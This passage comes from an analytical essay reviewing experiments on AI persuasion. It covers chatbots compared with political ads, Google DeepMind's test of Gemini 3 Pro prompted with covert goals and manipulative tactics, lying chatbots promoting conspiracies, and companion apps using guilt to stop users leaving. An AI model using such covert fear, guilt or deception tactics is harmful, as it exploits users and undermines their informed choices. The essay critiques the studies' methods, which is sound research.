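Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with political advertisements, which voters already see, in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. In the first, a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Other participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher argued for the same policy, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points and the teacher's video by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196.

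The second experiment covered three issues and used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot and the advertisements raised the share of people who supported the policy by nearly the same amount. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did slightly better.

Ten months later, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reported that newer models outperform advertisements. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants, but far fewer took part in a randomised comparison with an advertisement. In the first experiment, which made this comparison on a single issue, four models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, clearly more than the advertisement's 13.5.

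On the second issue, a higher minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le therefore took the advertisement's effect from the 2025 study, where it was 9.7 points, and reweighted that study's participants to resemble the new ones. The reweighting lowered the estimate to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. It can adjust only for characteristics that both studies measured. With the original 9.7 points, the chatbots' lead would be 3.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 7.3.

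The second experiment tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but had no advertisement group because Chen, Kalla and Le reasoned that the earlier models had already beaten the advertisement. The experiment can therefore rank the newer models against each other, but it can't measure how far ahead of advertisements they are.

The chatbots also wrote more in the 2026 study, with a median of 614 words per conversation in its first experiment, compared with 281 in the 2025 study's second experiment. This fits the idea that AI's advantage comes from writing more, but the models and their instructions had also changed.

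Another result makes it less likely that facts are responsible. Chen, Kalla and Le randomly gave some chatbots a plain instruction to persuade and others the 2025 experiments' instruction to persuade with information. That instruction had increased the effect by 27% over a basic one in the earlier experiments, but here it made little difference overall and cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers weren't significantly more persuasive either, although the researchers didn't randomize that feature. Asking for more facts evidently works with some models and not others.

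### Reaching people as well as persuading them

Participants in all these experiments agreed to take part, usually for pay. Chen and colleagues draw on a 1992 account of public opinion by the political scientist John Zaller, in which a person has to receive a message before they can accept it. Survey experiments measure acceptance. Campaigns also have to pay for reception, so the 2025 study estimated the cost of each persuaded voter:

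| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, users found through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, users of a survey website | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The last column is the cost divided by the effect as a proportion, so for the YouTube advertisement it is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100. The chatbot looks cheaper on these figures, which rest on very different assumptions about the two methods. Both had an effect of about 5 points five weeks after the first experiment. Chen and colleagues assumed that 100% of this effect would occur outside a survey for the chatbot, but only 1% for the advertisement, which was the lowest estimate among 12 experts they consulted.

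The median expert expected the advertisement's effect to fall to 14% of its survey value. That would make the effect 0.7 points and the cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14% of its survey value, each persuaded voter would cost between about $340 and $530. The ranking therefore depends on an assumption that none of these experiments tested.

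Reaching enough people is a separate problem. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the 2025 experiments, also cautions in its summary of them, *How do AI models persuade?*, that it is unclear how many people would choose to have such long, fact-heavy conversations outside a survey.

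### What people would otherwise have encountered

Tappin, who worked on both the 2025 experiments and the 2026 comparison with human experts, argues that no baseline is correct for every purpose. But for measuring the effect of chatbots on society, he thinks the correct baseline is whatever people would otherwise have been doing. A campaign that uses a chatbot might otherwise have emailed the same voters, shown them an advertisement, knocked on their doors or left them alone.

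In two experiments, people who explored crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who didn't explore the topic, but no more accurate than people who searched the internet. The chatbot's benefit to public knowledge therefore depends on how many people would otherwise have searched.

The same reasoning applies to persuasion, and the shares can be put into a formula:

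Net effect = share who would have met no persuasion × AI's total effect + share who would have met a canvasser × AI's lead over canvassers

In the 2026 experiments, AI's total effect was about 12.8 points and its lead over canvassers was 5.9 points. If 70% of the people who talk to a campaign's chatbot would otherwise have heard nothing, and 30% would have had a text conversation with a canvasser, the net effect among them is 0.7 × 12.8 + 0.3 × 5.9 = 10.7 points. If the shares are reversed, the net effect is 8.0 points. Nobody has good data on the actual shares.

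This formula leaves out the constrained AI because people would rarely encounter one. The finding that AI only ties with debaters when limited to human speed would falsely reassure someone estimating AI's influence on an election. This is the strongest reason to accept Tappin's baseline for questions about social impact.

But Tappin's comparison predicts only the result of using the technology or doing without it. Predicting the result of changing one feature requires a matched comparison. Suppose a regulator wants to make political chatbots less persuasive and is considering a limit on the length and speed of their replies. The net effect of 10.7 points doesn't show whether that would work. The matched comparison does, at least for the models tested, because slowing and shortening the replies together removed 4.2 of about 14 points. Similarly, the small effect of personal data suggests that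 banning its use would achieve little.

Tappin adds that the quality of persuasion matters as well as the amount, and that ordinary political advertisements are full of spin. A chatbot that makes some false claims might still leave voters better informed than the advertisement it replaces. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Participants' feeling that their partner had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. The effect on public knowledge will therefore depend on which models campaigns use and what those models replace.

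What people would otherwise have done is hard to measure and will change as AI spreads. Surveys rely on memory, and records of online activity miss conversations with friends. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as asking people to stop using a service for a while and recording what they do instead.

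## Google DeepMind's test of manipulative prompting

A chatbot can change people's minds by giving them good evidence, or by frightening them, making them feel guilty or lying to them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much these manipulative tactics add. The researchers, from Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

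### Two chatbots and a set of cards

In the public policy studies, 3,603 people considered a national issue, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, 3,309 people divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health studies, 3,189 people chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but had a greater risk of side effects. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the people in each domain to each of three conditions:

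- The *tactics* chatbot had a covert goal, such as turning the person against the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- The *goal-only* chatbot had the same kind of covert goal but no instruction to use those tactics. Its instructions also told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The *card* group had no chatbot. They turned over cards with short arguments that favoured one side, as the chatbots did.

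Everyone rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after seeing the chatbot or cards. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if someone who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards crossed the midpoint. For everyone else, they counted a belief as strengthened if the person moved at least half of the remaining distance to the favoured end of the scale. If that end was 100, someone who started at 60 would have to reach 80. These cut-offs discard a lot of information, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip while a move from 60 to 79 counts as no change.

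Participants then had two chances to act on their view. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate some of a bonus payment to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to consult a financial adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen investment strategy. In health, they could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, but presented the choices as real.

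Some of these actions are doubtful signs of manipulation. People may ask for a professional's opinion because the chatbot convinced them, or because they don't trust what it told them. People could stake their bonus on whatever strategy they had chosen, so more staking may reflect greater confidence rather than obedience to the chatbot.

### Results by domain

| Outcome | Tactics chatbot | Goal-only chatbot | Cards |
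|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
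| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: gave up bonus | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, both chatbots changed more beliefs than the cards and won more signatures, but they didn't significantly increase donations. In finance, both had a much larger effect on beliefs than the cards and led more people to stake their bonus. In health, the tactics chatbot flipped more beliefs than the cards, while the goal-only chatbot strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards. Neither chatbot significantly affected what people did about their health.

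### Which difference measures manipulation

The gap between the tactics chatbot and the cards has two parts:

Tactics − cards = (goal-only − cards) + (tactics − goal-only)

The difference between the goal-only chatbot and the cards shows how much more or less the chatbot persuades people than the cards do. It provides little evidence about manipulation, because that chatbot had no instruction to manipulate. The difference between the two chatbots is relevant to manipulative tactics.

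In finance, the tactics chatbot flipped 30 percentage points more people than the cards did, and the goal-only chatbot accounts for 27 of those points. On policy, it accounts for about 14 of 18. A team that had tested only the tactics chatbot and the cards could easily have attributed the whole gap to manipulation. In health, the goal-only chatbot flipped 6 points fewer people than the cards did, but adding the tactics raised the result by 14 points, putting the tactics chatbot 9 points ahead of the cards (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding).

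Like many written messages, the cards also don't isolate the effect of conversation. They couldn't answer questions or respond to objections. Their six arguments totalled roughly 200 words in the UK policy studies, while the chatbots replied at least five times, so people probably spent longer with the chatbots and saw more arguments. The apparent source differed too. The policy cards were presented as summaries of opinions from Google search results, the finance cards quoted supposed analysts, and the health cards quoted supposed members of focus groups. Any of these differences could explain why a chatbot did better or worse than the cards.

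### More manipulation, similar outcomes

To check how the chatbots behaved, Akbulut and colleagues had another AI model look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. The cues included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency and attacks on other groups of people. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the tactics chatbot's responses and 8.8% of the goal-only chatbot's.

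Yet the two chatbots differed significantly on only three of the 12 outcomes, none of them in policy. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful. That is fair, but the results suggest that the tactics made some difference. The tactics chatbot scored higher on all 12 outcomes, though sometimes by less than a point. When the counts for both belief measures are combined across all three domains, about 55% of people changed as intended after talking to the tactics chatbot, compared with 49% after the goal-only one, a gap of 6 points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 8). Without the health studies, the gap is just under 4 points and its interval still excludes zero.

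This calculation was done after the fact and combines quite different tasks, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. But it suggests that many of the separate comparisons had too few participants. The policy studies had about 520 people per chatbot for the measure of flipped beliefs. By Lehr's rule, that is enough to reliably detect a difference of about 9 points or more, but the observed difference was between 3 and 4.

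Cues also appeared in both conditions. If each conversation had five replies and cues appeared independently in each reply, 84% of conversations with the tactics chatbot and 37% of those with the goal-only chatbot would contain at least one cue. If seeing a cue made people 10 percentage points more likely to flip, the expected difference between the groups would be only (0.84 − 0.37) × 10 = 4.7 points.

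The cue counts are uncertain. The AI judge agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it was accurate only 57% of the time on a harder set built from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. In a small sample from that harder set, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 30.3% and 8.8% may therefore both be fairly inaccurate, although a gap that large probably reflects a real difference in behaviour.

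Akbulut and colleagues also found that attacks on other groups, and attempts to make people doubt sources such as the news media, were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less. They didn't randomly assign these cues, so the result for fear may have arisen because the chatbot appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

### Why health and finance were exceptions

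The three significant differences between the chatbots all favoured the tactics chatbot, by 7 points for strengthened beliefs in finance, 9 for strengthened beliefs in health and 14 for flipped beliefs in health. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether the tactics chatbot was more manipulative in the domains where it was more persuasive.

The tactics chatbot may simply have been better to talk to. Participants rated how knowledgeable the chatbot was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the tactics chatbot scored higher than the goal-only one by 0.04 points on policy, 0.15 in finance and 0.54 in health. The gap in beliefs was also largest in health. The goal-only health chatbot was the least helpful and most repetitive of the six, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health may have made it stick closely to the information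 in its instructions. If the tactics prompt loosened that caution, people may have changed their minds because the chatbot had more to say. But people may also rate a chatbot as knowledgeable because it has persuaded them.

The goal-only chatbot was also told not to deceive, so the comparison varies both the use of manipulative tactics and the freedom to make things up. A chatbot that invented an impressive clinical trial might persuade people without frightening them or making them feel guilty.

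### How persuasive cards shrink the effect

Akbulut and colleagues report their main results as *odds ratios*. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who have it divided by the share who don't, and an odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. Suppose 40% of people change their minds after talking to an AI, for odds of 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. If 25% change their minds after reading the cards, for odds of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, the odds ratio is 2.0. If the cards are better written and 40% of their readers change their minds, the odds ratio falls to 1.0, even though the AI changed as many minds as before.

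Something similar happened in the health studies. The tactics chatbot strengthened the beliefs of 59% of the relevant people in health and 49% in finance, but its odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. The difference comes from the cards, which strengthened beliefs in 58% of people in health and 17% in finance. If the finance cards had been as persuasive as the health ones, the finance odds ratio would have been about 0.7, and the chatbot would have appeared less persuasive than the cards.

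Akbulut and colleagues describe AI manipulation as highly effective in finance and least effective in health. They acknowledge that the cards may partly explain this difference, because supposed reviews by ordinary people may have been more convincing than analysts' opinions or search results. Without a no-message baseline in each domain, the raw percentages also can't show how the domains rank.

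Uneven dropout may also have biased the finance result. The card group ended up with 1,020 people, compared with about 1,145 in each chatbot group. With equal random assignment, chance would produce an imbalance that large less than 1% of the time. Either the researchers assigned fewer people to the cards or more people dropped out of that group, in which case those who remained may not be comparable to the chatbot groups.

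The study also found that participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons combined all three conditions, including the cards, so they show that people in different countries change their answers or give up money at different rates, but not that AI manipulation works better in one country than another. Testing that would require comparing the gap between the two chatbots across countries.

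### The test in Gemini 3 Pro's safety report

Google DeepMind uses this kind of experiment to help decide whether a model is safe to release. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), which sets capability levels at which a model may need extra safeguards. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.

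For each model, the company had 421 people in the UK talk to a chatbot prompted to manipulate them and compared them with 189 who read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures. It did not change them significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative cues more often.

Every chatbot in this test had manipulative instructions, so the test cannot show how much the manipulation contributed. That may not matter for a framework concerned with additional harm, since a model that persuades people into something harmful is dangerous whatever its methods. The choice of cards matters more, because if the company judges models by their odds ratios, a more persuasive set of cards makes every model look safer.

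The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro does not depend on the cards in the same way, but it is imprecise. Only some participants count towards each belief measure. If about half of the 421 did, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more between the models, so it might well have missed a moderate increase in manipulative ability.

### Varying only the tactics

A stricter experiment would give two chatbots the same facts and let only one of them use manipulative tactics. Researchers could restrict both chatbots to a list of checked facts for each topic and set the same target length for each reply. Where the manipulative chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, the other would restate a fact neutrally. A third group of participants could chat about something unrelated. Detecting the 6-point difference in Gemini's combined results would take about 1,100 people per chatbot,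 and detecting a 3-point difference would take about 4,400.

This works for appeals to guilt or fear and for social pressure, but not for deception, because a chatbot that lies cannot use the same facts as one that doesn't. The closest match for a deceptive chatbot is an honest one that makes the same number of claims, equally relevant and specific.

No published experiment appears to have met all these conditions for manipulative tactics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its 233 participants faced hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral chatbot tried to help them, a second had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden goal plus a set of manipulative strategies from psychology.

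In the emotional problems, 42.3% of decisions shifted to a harmful option when the chatbot had only the hidden goal and 41.5% when it also had the strategies, compared with 12.8% with the neutral chatbot. Adding the strategies made no significant difference in either the emotional or the financial problems. Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives alone are enough to cause harm. But if the participants were evenly split, each chatbot had about 39 people per type of problem, each making three decisions. With groups that small, the strategies could have raised or lowered the rate of harmful decisions by more than 10 points without producing a significant difference.

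The gap between the neutral chatbot and the others is much larger, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the goal. The neutral chatbot tried to guide people to the good option while the others tried to guide them away from it, so the gap includes the benefit of good advice. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to give everyone the same chatbot and disclose its goal to only some participants, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their political chatbot.

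### Honest and dishonest chatbots

Experiments on deception have used more closely matched conditions. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot's instructions allowed it to lie, and by 4.55 points when they required accurate arguments. The accuracy requirement reduced the share of checkable claims that were false from 22.8% to 5.9%, but the number of checkable claims stayed at about 12 per conversation. The honest chatbot therefore wasn't less persuasive merely because it offered less information.

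The two versions ran in separate studies with about 800 people each, so participants were not randomly assigned between them, though the difference is probably too large to be due to chance. The claims were also overwhelmingly false. An honest advocate for a false theory has little good evidence to offer, and lying should help much less when the advocate's position is true or the question is one of values. When GPT-4o argued against the theories, the instruction to be accurate made no significant difference.

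In their 2025 experiments on political chatbots, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a randomised comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1. Both were told to use information, but only one was told to use fabricated information. That version was 0.73 points less persuasive. The difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval implied by the p-value rules out a gain of more than about 0.3 points. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions were nearly equally accurate. The result shows that telling this model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, but it doesn't show that fabrication itself is ineffective.

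*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI with paid human persuaders. Two AI models were better than the humans at steering people to wrong answers, but only one of them was better at steering people to right answers. This suggests that AI may have a more consistent advantage over humans when it misleads. It doesn't show that an AI is more persuasive when it lies than when it tells the truth, because the truthful and deceptive persuaders argued for different answers.

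Some tactics are easier to isolate because they consist of a single message. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how chatbots that offer friendship or romance respond when users say goodbye. Popular apps answered 37% of goodbyes with an emotionally manipulative attempt to keep the user from leaving, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 Americans, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Researchers can hold everything before the goodbye constant and vary only the reply, which makes this an unusually clean test of manipulation. But the ratio is large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye. If they would otherwise have stayed for five seconds, a fourteenfold increase would keep them for 70 seconds.

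### What EU law appears to require

Akbulut and colleagues read Article 5 of the EU's AI Act and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. But besides a changed decision and significant harm, Article 5(1)(a) requires the technique to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Experiments would need different comparisons to test for these elements.

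The distortion part of the test appears to require comparing the AI with the same AI arguing for the same thing without the technique, because the distortion has to come from the technique. Comparing the AI with cards would count persuasive honest arguments as distortion. The harm part appears to require a comparison with what people would have done without the AI system.

The two comparisons can give very different estimates of harm. Suppose the fund promoted in the finance studies had ruined its investors. Among people who had initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the tactics chatbot, 62% after the goal-only chatbot and 35% after the cards. The company could compare the two chatbots and argue that its manipulative tactics had harmed about 3 people in 100, while a regulator could compare the tactics chatbot with the cards and argue that the chatbot had harmed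 30.

The Act's wording supports the company's comparison because the Act ties the changed decision to the technique. But a regulator could reply that the goal-only chatbot is the wrong alternative, because it also had a covert goal. An honest company might have offered a chatbot that took no side. Akbulut and colleagues tested such a chatbot on simulated users and found manipulative cues in only 1.9% of its responses, but no human participants talked to it. Adding it to the experiment with human participants would show the combined effect of the covert goal and the tactics.

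The Code of Practice is for developers of general-purpose models, who have to assess risks before anyone has misused a model. They mainly need to know what a manipulator could do with the new model that wasn't already possible. That appears to require comparing the new model, prompted to be as manipulative as possible, with the best existing alternatives, such as older models or skilled human persuaders, for which cards are a poor substitute.

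Experiments can measure distortion more directly than significant harm, which no ethics committee would let researchers cause. Switching from one invented fund to another doesn't show that someone's judgement was impaired, since a good argument can also make people switch. Researchers could ask participants to name the main drawback of the option they chose, or explain the chatbot's tactics afterwards and let them choose again. If people who had talked to the manipulative chatbot knew less about their choice or reversed it more often, that would be better evidence of an uninformed decision than the switch itself.
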